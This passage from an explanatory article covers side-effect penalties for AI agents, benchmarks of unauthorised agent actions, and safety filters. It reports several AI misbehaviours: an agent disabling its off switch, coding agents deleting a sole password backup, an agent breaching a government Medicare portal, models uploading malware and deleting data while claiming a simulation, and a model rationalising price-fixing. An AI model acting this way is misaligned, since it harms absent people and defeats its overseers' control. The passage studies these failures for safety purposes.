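Each V is one possibility for how well others could do from that state, and P(V) is its probability. The *caring coefficient* α₂ sets the weight given to how well others could do, and α₁ sets the weight given to the agent's own reward.

A small gridworld shows how the three methods differ. While Alice is out, a robot has to carry a parcel from her cupboard to the front door. It gets 1 point for succeeding and loses 0.01 for each move. A vase stands on the direct route, and going around it takes two extra moves. The robot also holds the only key to the cupboard, and hanging the key on its hook would take one more move.

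For AUP and the future-task method, suppose the robot has ten equally important goals or tasks to consider, four of which need an intact vase. For the considerate robot, suppose Alice is equally likely to want the vase or the cupboard that evening, and will lose 0.4 points if she can't have the one she wants. The table leaves out small differences in distance.

| Method | Cost of breaking the vase (saves 0.02) | Cost of keeping the key (saves 0.01) | What the robot does |
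|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0 | 0 | Breaks the vase, keeps the key |
| AUP, λ = 0.67 | 0.27 | 0 | Spares the vase, keeps the key |
| Future tasks, β = 1 | 0.40 | 0 | Spares the vase, keeps the key |
| Considerate, α₂ = 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Spares the vase, returns the key |

AUP and the future-task method protect the vase without any information about Alice. But they measure only what the *robot* can do, and a robot holding the key can still open the cupboard, so they give it no reason to return the key. The considerate robot returns the key because Alice might need it, but it needs a reasonable guess about what she wants. Its behavior also depends on α₂. For example, when α₂ is between 0.05 and 0.1, it returns the key but breaks the vase.

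### Results in small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds with 30 random goals. The agent avoided every side effect they set up, such as pushing a crate into a corner or bumping into a person. As few as five random goals were enough. The successful version could plan nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world. A version that learned by trial and error, without such a model, disabled its off switch.

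Krakovna and colleagues compared their future-task method with a simpler one that rewards an agent for being able to return to its starting state. The simpler reward is useless when the task is irreversible, because completing the task forfeits the reward whatever else the agent does. In a puzzle where the agent had to collect coins, which then disappeared, the agent with the simpler reward pushed both boxes into positions from which nobody could retrieve them. The future-task agent went around the boxes. With three boxes, the exact future-task method ran out of memory, and an approximate version caused about one side effect per run, compared with three for an agent with no such reward.

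*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) extended AUP to larger simulated worlds, but warned developers not to rely blindly on even a well-tested penalty. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) reviewed such methods and concluded that important problems remained unsolved.

### Compared with what?

One such problem is choosing the *baseline*, the situation the agent compares the results of its actions to. Each of the three obvious baselines can make an agent behave badly.

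| Baseline | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The starting state | The agent stops a pallet that was on its way to a worker, because the pallet's movement counts as a change |
| The state if the agent had never acted | The agent rescues a vase from a conveyor belt, collects its reward, and puts the vase back to be destroyed |
| The state if the agent does nothing from now on | The agent leaves a door open, and the wind knocks over a vase |

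Turner and colleagues observed the first two failures in their tests and chose the third baseline to avoid them. Krakovna and colleagues then showed how that baseline fails when an agent has to open a door to leave the house and the wind will then break a vase. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing more, so the baseline includes a broken vase and the agent has no incentive to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing with a world in which the agent never acted, the baseline that led Turner's agent to put the rescued vase back.

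Each group prevents one failure but allows the other. A person would close the door and leave the rescued vase alone because they know the rescue was meant to keep the vase unbroken. None of these baselines includes that information.

### When doing nothing is harmful

Suppose the robot notices that Alice has left a tap running and her bath is about to overflow. Krakovna and colleagues would not count the flood as a side effect, because the robot did not cause it, so their method gives the robot no reason to turn off the tap. AUP may discourage turning it off, because the robot would have different abilities in a dry apartment than in a flooded one. The considerate robot turns off the tap if it cares enough about Alice's prospects.

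It makes sense not to reward agents for preventing every bad outcome, since an agent rewarded that way might take away the sushi. But a rule that ignores the harm of inaction is too weak for a robot alone in someone's home.

Doing nothing can also cause harm, as stopping can for a car or a walking robot. A software agent that stops halfway through moving a colleague's files may leave two incomplete copies. The baseline then has to be a fallback action that designers have checked, such as finishing the copy before deleting anything. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal by Kosoy to compare the agent with one that always hands the decision to a human. This is attractive when someone is available to decide, but in this example the colleague is asleep and can't.

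### Whose prospects count

The example of the considerate robot and the key comes from an experiment by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues. Two agents each had to make a box in a factory, which only one key could open. With α₂ close to zero, the first agent left with the key and scored −24, while the second scored −123. When α₂ was above about 0.011, the first agent returned the key, which lowered its own score by 1 point and raised the second agent's by 90. When α₂ was above 1, the first agent let the second use the key first, which raised the second agent's score but not their total.

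An agent that cares more about one person can hurt another. In a second example, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden that belongs to one of them. A coefficient sets how much the first agent cares about the garden's owner. At 0, the first agent ignores the garden, and at 1, it walks around it. At 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which also forces the third agent to take the longer path. Someone has to choose these coefficients, and a designer could use a negative one to make an agent harm a person deliberately.

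Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues propose other formulas, including one that counts only the worst-off person and one that penalizes the agent for leaving people worse off than at the start but gives no credit for making them better off. All of these require the agent to compare gains and losses between people, who may value things on very different scales. They also give no weight to people the designers forgot.

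The method assumes that other people arrive only after the agent has finished, which is roughly true of a household robot that works while the residents are out. Even then, the agent can affect what they know. If the robot hangs Alice's key on a more convenient hook without telling her, she may not find it. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) studies such changes to people's knowledge and beliefs. It extends an existing method to avoid some of them, but describes the general problem as an important open challenge.

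### Language-model agents since 2025

Language model agents now do office work and write software, and they have far more ways to affect absent people than a robot in a gridworld does. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), most research on their side effects has measured the problem without training agents to avoid it.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the agent made a change or sent a message that the user had not authorized. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Neither is the newest model in its family. About half of the runs with unauthorized actions had effects outside the workspace, such as an email to a customer.

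Agents failed most often on ambiguous tasks, acting without asking in 38.8% of them although their instructions told them to ask. In one such task, a user asked an agent to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when there were two, and the safe response was to ask which one. On the other tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized change. The test measures only whether a change was authorized, so an unwanted but harmless comment on a ticket counts as much as a leaked document.

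Coding agents make similar mistakes. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, asked agents to tidy a folder that held two junk files, two project files and an old-looking backup that was the only copy of a company's passwords. Three of the four products they tested deleted the backup. An agent could easily mistake such a file for one its owner had neglected. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), coding agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management tasks.

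Agents often seem to recognize a harm only when someone points it out. In one set of scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was allowed to change. When Qu and colleagues removed that statement, it overstepped in 17.1% of runs. *SEAM* (2026) found a similar effect in agents that operate a computer through its screen. When only the screen showed that a task would cause harm, open-weight and flagship models that did not reason first carried it out in 71% to 92% of cases. Reasoning reduced this to between 18% and 52%. When the user's instruction included one sentence describing the hazard, the rate for general-purpose models fell to between 1% and 22%. The models could recognize the harm when it was described but often failed to infer it from the screen, and an absent person can't provide that description.

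Training can help when designers can specify what to avoid. *RLVP* (2026) rewarded agents for success and separately penalized them for breaking rules, such as a requirement to read something before changing it. In simple administration and customer-service tasks, nearly every run followed the rules after this training, and the success rate stayed high. On a harder benchmark, harmful actions fell to about a sixth, but the small model rarely completed the tasks with or without the penalty.

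In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted the AUP penalty to language models. They replaced the random goals with scores from several smaller models, and raised the penalty's weight after each violation and lowered it otherwise. In a text adventure game, an agent that played only for points made unethical choices 21.5% of the time. With a target of 15%, the rate fell to 12.7% and the agent scored about as many points. With a target of 5%, the rate fell to 6.2%, but the average score dropped from 54 to 39.5.

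Overman and Bayati's version still needs a baseline. The game has no option to do nothing, so they used whichever choice involved the fewest violations. This works only if software can already recognize violations, whereas the original AUP was meant for harms that nobody had listed.

A simpler safeguard is to treat actions that are hard to undo differently. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes that developers record in advance how reversible each of an agent's actions is, so that software can check the record before the agent acts. Qu and colleagues also found that an agent framework that asks before continuing overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for more permissive frameworks. But the agent asks its user, who may not own the file or know what it is for. If the file belongs to the sleeping colleague, the agent can leave it alone, or move it somewhere recoverable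 and leave a note saying where.

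## AI agents acting in companies, markets and public systems

A software agent can harm people who are nowhere near it and do not know it exists. Suppose a manager at a housing association tells an agent at 11 p.m. to remove duplicate tenant records by morning. The engineer who maintains the database is asleep. One tenant has the same name and address as his father, so their records look like duplicates. The city council's computer copies the records at 2 a.m., and the council uses that copy to pay the tenant's rent support. The official in charge does not know that an agent is changing the records.

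The agent can't tell what any of the three people wants. The engineer could explain which records matter, but she won't read a message until morning. The tenant would object if he knew, but like the pedestrian wearing headphones, he doesn't know he has a reason to signal. The official will see that a record has disappeared and will probably assume that someone at the association decided to remove it.

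A car has a second or two to respond to the child at the kerb, but this agent has no physical need to finish tonight. If the manager could wait until noon, the agent could ask the engineer. Users and designers therefore largely determine how much a software agent can learn about other people's intentions.

### Agents that carry on regardless

An agent can protect absent people only if it notices when it should stop or ask. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, tested this in agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. They call failing to notice *blind goal-directedness*, a tendency to pursue the user's goal even when it is unsafe, impossible or wrong for the situation.

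The 90 tasks take place on a simulated desktop computer and fall into three kinds, with 30 tasks in each. In the first kind, the instruction sounds harmless but isn't in context, such as a request to share meeting notes from a file that also contains private ones. In the second, the instruction is ambiguous. For example, a user asks the agent to run the script that tidies a folder, but the folder contains two scripts and one deletes everything. In the third, the goal is contradictory or impossible, such as protecting confidential files by giving everyone full access to them.

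A language model judged whether each agent set out to do something undesirable and whether it fully carried it out. The table gives averages for nine models.

| Kind of task | Set out to do it | Carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful in context | 81.1% | 52.5% |
| Ambiguous | 74.0% | 42.6% |
| Contradictory or impossible | 87.4% | 28.9% |
| All tasks | 80.8% | 41.3% |

Some models seemed safe only because they were incompetent. The small model Llama-3.2-11B set out to do something undesirable in 88.8% of tasks but succeeded in only 17.7%. Instructions to pause and reflect before each step helped several other models, reducing the share of tasks in which they set out to do something undesirable from 63.3% to 21.1% for Claude Opus 4 and from 84.4% to 44.4% for GPT-4.1. But some agents wrote that an action was insecure, recommended a safer one, and then took the insecure action anyway.

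These rates do not show how often agents cause harm in ordinary work, because Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks until they reliably produced the behavior. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones they tested. In many of the tasks, the person at risk is the user, who might be watching, whereas the housing association's engineer and tenant can't step in if the agent fails to check.

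### Which driving rules have counterparts

Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) argue in *Human-AI Safety* that methods for keeping cars and aircraft safe around people should extend to AI systems in general. Some rules in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, resemble driving rules, although OpenAI compares them to software security practices. The other counterparts in the table are analogies with the driving rules described earlier.

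| Driving rule | Counterpart for a software agent | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe following distance | Leave people time to object before a change becomes permanent | Analogy |
| Right of way is given, not taken | Act only within a scope agreed with the user | OpenAI |
| Take extra care where the view is poor | Look for people and programs that depend on a file before changing it | Analogy |
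| Keep the ability to stop | Prepare for a sudden shutdown before taking an irreversible step | OpenAI |
| Plan for a bounded worst case | Check that a fallback would work for a range of human behavior | Bajcsy and Fisac |

### Time to object

A car's following distance gives it room to react and brake. For a software agent, the equivalent is the time T between making a change and the moment when nobody can undo it. That time should be long enough for someone to notice the change, decide whether it is wrong and reverse it:

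T ≥ T_notice + T_decide + T_reverse.

Suppose the agent merges the records at 11 p.m. The engineer sees its message at 7 a.m., takes an hour to find the mistake and two more to restore the records, and finishes 11 hours after the merge. The association keeps backups for 30 days, but the council collects its copy at 2 a.m. and the association can't undo what the council does with it, so T is only three hours. If the agent waited until just after 2 a.m., the next collection would be 24 hours away and the engineer would finish restoring the records eight hours after the merge.

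A large institution may need much longer. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records or personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

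| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team sees the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

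The agency took almost 36 hours to notice the email and five days to confirm the problem. Eleven hours would be enough for the housing association's engineer, but that time would have run out before anyone at the agency read the message.

Most of the delay came before OpenAI told the agency anything. Drivers can usually see the car they must respond to, but people affected by a software agent may have no way of detecting it, so waiting protects them only if someone tells them what has happened. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself did not discover or disclose two other incidents, both of which it rated "critical", until months later.

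### Access is not permission

A software agent with access to a system may still lack permission to use it.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during security tests. Each model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment had left the connection open. The instructions did not specify which systems the model was allowed to enter.

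One of the models, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's systems and the company had the same name as the fictional target. It then downloaded user data and deleted records. The model almost never questioned whether it had permission, but it went ahead significantly less often when researchers reran parts of the incident with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

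OpenAI requires the user and the agent to agree on a *scope of autonomy*. The scope specifies which goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when the agent must pause for approval. The agent may not go beyond it without approval, even if doing so seems to be in the user's interest. OpenAI warns against a scope so narrow that the agent constantly asks for confirmation, since the user may start approving everything out of habit.

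An agreed scope protects the user better than it protects anyone else. The manager can let the agent edit the association's records, but can't accept the risk of losing rent support on the tenant's behalf. On the road, public rules that both parties can know in advance determine who has priority. A software agent might need permission from whoever is responsible for each thing it affects, which in this case includes the council as well as the manager.

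Writing a rule also doesn't ensure that AI agents will follow it. By October 2025, OpenAI had prohibited its models from hacking without explicit authorization, but the company acknowledged in the document containing that rule that its production models did not yet fully follow the rules. Eight months later, one of its agents broke into the Medicare portal.

### Dependents that the agent cannot see

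A file or service may have *dependents*, people or programs that rely on it. The council's computer is one such dependent, and the agent may find no mention of it in the database. This is similar to occlusion on the road, except that a software agent can often find what is hidden by checking who has recently opened a file and searching for programs that refer to it. The agents that ran the wrong script in the blind goal-directedness study could have read both scripts first.

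When usage records are incomplete, engineers sometimes run a "scream test", in which they switch off a service that seems unused and wait to see whether anyone complains. The test is informative only if whoever or whatever depends on the service would react. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a monthly payment program needs a particular file. A one-week test has a 77% chance of missing the day when the program runs, so a week without complaints lowers the probability only from 50% to 43%.

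A scream test, in which an agent turns off a service to see who complains, is safe only if the agent can restore the service and a temporary loss does no serious harm. Staff can manage for a week without a lunch menu, but losing a hospital's list of patients' allergies for even an hour could kill someone. The test also assumes that people know whom to tell. A tenant whose money hasn't arrived may call the council rather than whoever is running the test.

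### Stopping in the middle of a transaction

A software agent that stops partway through a payment may have taken money out of one account without paying it into another. Within a single database, engineers prevent this by grouping the steps into a *transaction*, which either completes in full or leaves everything as it was. A transaction cannot undo an email the agent has already sent or a payment another organization has already processed.

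OpenAI requires every scope of autonomy to include a shutdown timer, after which the agent must stop until someone approves a new scope. Any agents it delegates work to must also obey requests to stop. Because a shutdown could come at any time, OpenAI suggests that agents back up data before irreversible steps, rehearse operations, and document what they did and how to reverse it.

An agent could also use the condition behind passive safety and start a step only if it could finish or reverse that step before it has to stop. Suppose its timer runs out at 6 a.m., merging a batch of records takes 10 minutes, and reversing a faulty merge takes up to 20. The agent should not start a batch after 5:30.

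An agent also needs a way to give up, because one that has to complete every task may treat a prohibited action as its only way forward. In one of the incidents Anthropic assessed, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organizations' systems after it was unable to abort its task. The company has since added a test with no permitted solution, in which the right response is to stop trying.

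### Where the comparison with driving breaks down

The driving rules depend on physical limits. A child can run only so fast, and a car can injure only the people it reaches. An agent can delete one record or 100,000 with almost the same command, and the number of records is a poor guide to the harm. Deleting 100,000 old web addresses may affect nobody, while deleting one record stops the tenant's support. Without a physical limit, engineers have no obvious worst case to use in their calculations.

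Software agents also work in environments that have no common layout. Mobileye could test RSS against a standard list of crash scenarios because roads around the world have similar lanes and junctions. But each organization arranges its files, permissions and working practices differently, and often nobody has written the arrangement down.

Harm on the road is usually immediate and stays near the car, but a software error can go unnoticed and be copied into other systems. A tenant may discover a mistake in his record only when his rent is due. By then the council may have passed its own copy to other departments, and correcting the original record won't correct those copies.

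Software agents are in some respects easier to make safe than cars. An agent can often rehearse on copied data and keep a backup of the original, whereas a car can't rehearse its encounter with a particular child or undo an injury. An agent can also often wait for an answer with little disruption, so the reasons for letting a car proceed under uncertainty, such as traffic behind it, are weaker for an agent whose task isn't urgent.

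### Deciding that nobody real is there

A software agent can wrongly decide that the people and organizations it affects are not real, which is a stranger mistake than a self-driving car concluding that nobody is behind a parked van when someone is.

Anthropic considers the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 the most worrying. The model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. It then used information from one of those systems to enter a real security company's database. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that it was working in a simulation.

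When Anthropic first reported three of the incidents in July, it largely accepted such statements and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure. It revised that view in September after further experiments. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model individual results from the incident without the preceding events, and the copies were much more likely to recognize signs of a real system. When the researchers reran the incident with stronger evidence that it was real, the model more often acknowledged that it might cause harm, but its behavior did not change meaningfully until the evidence was unambiguous.

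Anthropic concludes that its models interpreted evidence in ways that favored continuing with the task, and were willing to cause harm to complete it. It found no attempt by the models to hide their actions, and its search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe. It believes such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out an attack. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate independently.

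In a simulated version of the incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the 30% figure implies for real systems.

OpenAI's rule for this situation is that a model should act as if its side effects were real unless explicitly instructed otherwise. The Claude models had been given instructions that described a simulation, so this exception might have excused them. Under a stricter rule, evidence that real people were involved would override such an instruction. An agent that mistakes a simulation for reality leaves an exercise unsolved, but the opposite mistake may harm people. Even an agent that was right 99% of the time when it decided nobody real was involved would be wrong in about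 10 of every 1,000 such cases.

### A safety filter for software

Bajcsy and Fisac propose that a separate mechanism check an AI system's actions before it takes them. This *safety filter* has three parts:

1. A fallback policy tries only to prevent serious harm and ignores the task.
2. A monitor checks whether the fallback would still work after the action that the system wants to take.
3. An intervention scheme allows the action if it passes and otherwise replaces it with one that does.

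In the housing example, the agent might propose deleting the duplicates permanently. The fallback is to restore them from a backup. The monitor rejects the deletion if it would also remove the backup, or if the council would copy the changed records before anyone could restore them. The filter might then have the agent mark the suspected duplicates for the engineer instead.

The most permissive filter uses the calculation behind the backward reachable set described earlier, with a conversation or a computer system in place of a road. Let z be the AI system's internal picture of the situation, and let ℓ(z) measure how far that picture is from a failure, with negative values meaning failure. The value of the present situation is

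V(z₀) = max over AI policies, min over human policies, of the smallest ℓ(z_t) at any future time t.

If V is zero or more, the system can avoid failure whatever the person does within the assumed limits. Bajcsy and Fisac give the example of a chatbot that helps a child make popcorn. "Put it in a bowl" is harmless in itself, but the child may choose a metal bowl and microwave it. The filter would look ahead and specify a microwave-safe bowl.

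With a safety filter, a system that starts in a safe state provably stays safe, whatever actions its task software proposes, provided that the filter's monitor is accurate and people stay within the assumed limits. According to Bajcsy and Fisac, as of 2024 engineers had built such filters only for physical systems. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (2025) also argues for using control theory to make AI safer, with particular attention to physical systems.

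The proof guarantees only that the system's *internal picture* never contains a failure, and that picture may be wrong. If Claude Mythos 5 had represented every organization it entered as simulated, a filter that relied on that representation could have approved all of its actions. Anthropic found a similar weakness in monitors that read a model's reasoning. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's monitors for blocking actions as they happen reliably caught the behavior. A filter for software agents therefore needs evidence about who is affected that does not come from the agent's own account.

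Designers must also define what counts as a failure. Bajcsy and Fisac list four ways to do this: rules set by society and designers, common sense extracted from AI models, direct feedback from a person, and needs inferred by watching that person over time. The last two are little help to the tenant, who has never dealt with the agent. His protection depends on whether somebody has written a suitable rule or the model's common sense includes the fact that a father and son can share a name.

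### Making companies responsible

After the Medicare breach, the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator could penalize companies that break mandatory safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly". Prompt reporting would address the longest delay in the Medicare case, though the announcement included no specific deadline.

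The government also accepted a recommendation to consider changes to criminal law. One suggestion is a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that develop a model which engages in harmful conduct and do not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Like the duty of care behind RSS, this would require courts or regulators to decide what is reasonable. Backups, a shutdown timer and a check for dependents might all count as reasonable steps. But a company that had taken every reasonable step would not have committed the offence, and the tenant could still be without his money. A rule like Germany's liability for vehicle keepers could compensate him without proof that the company was careless.

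Another approach, known as *law-following AI*, is to design agents that refuse to break the law even when their users tell them to. OpenAI makes not breaking the law one of its highest-level rules for its models, but forbids them to enforce the law on their own initiative. Such a rule would cover breaking into a government portal, but it would protect the sleeping engineer less, because merging the wrong records may be legal.

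A model may break a rule that it can state. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 rationalized taking part in price-fixing during a business simulation, after earlier describing the practice as unethical. In a real market, the customers paying the higher prices would probably not know about the price-fixing, so they could not object to it.

### Five seconds in a falling market

Financial exchanges have long dealt with machines that act faster than people can respond. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of their losses, in what became known as the *flash crash*. Automated programs were rapidly trading futures contracts based on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. As their price fell, a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to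 rise.

Five seconds is a very long time for a trading program. It is also long enough for a person already watching the market to notice that something is wrong and hold back an order, but not to find out why prices are falling. The exchange did not have to work out what any trader or program intended, because the pause applied to all of them. For other kinds of agent, a pause would have to be long enough for the people who need to respond, which could mean a night for the housing association's engineer and at least several days for an agency like Services Australia.

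The pause in 2010 covered only the futures contracts. Many individual shares kept falling on other exchanges, and some briefly sold for a penny. Exchanges had records of the trades and authority over them, so they were able to cancel thousands of the most extreme ones later. The housing association can pause its own database and restore the tenant's record, but it has no authority to restart a payment that the council has stopped.
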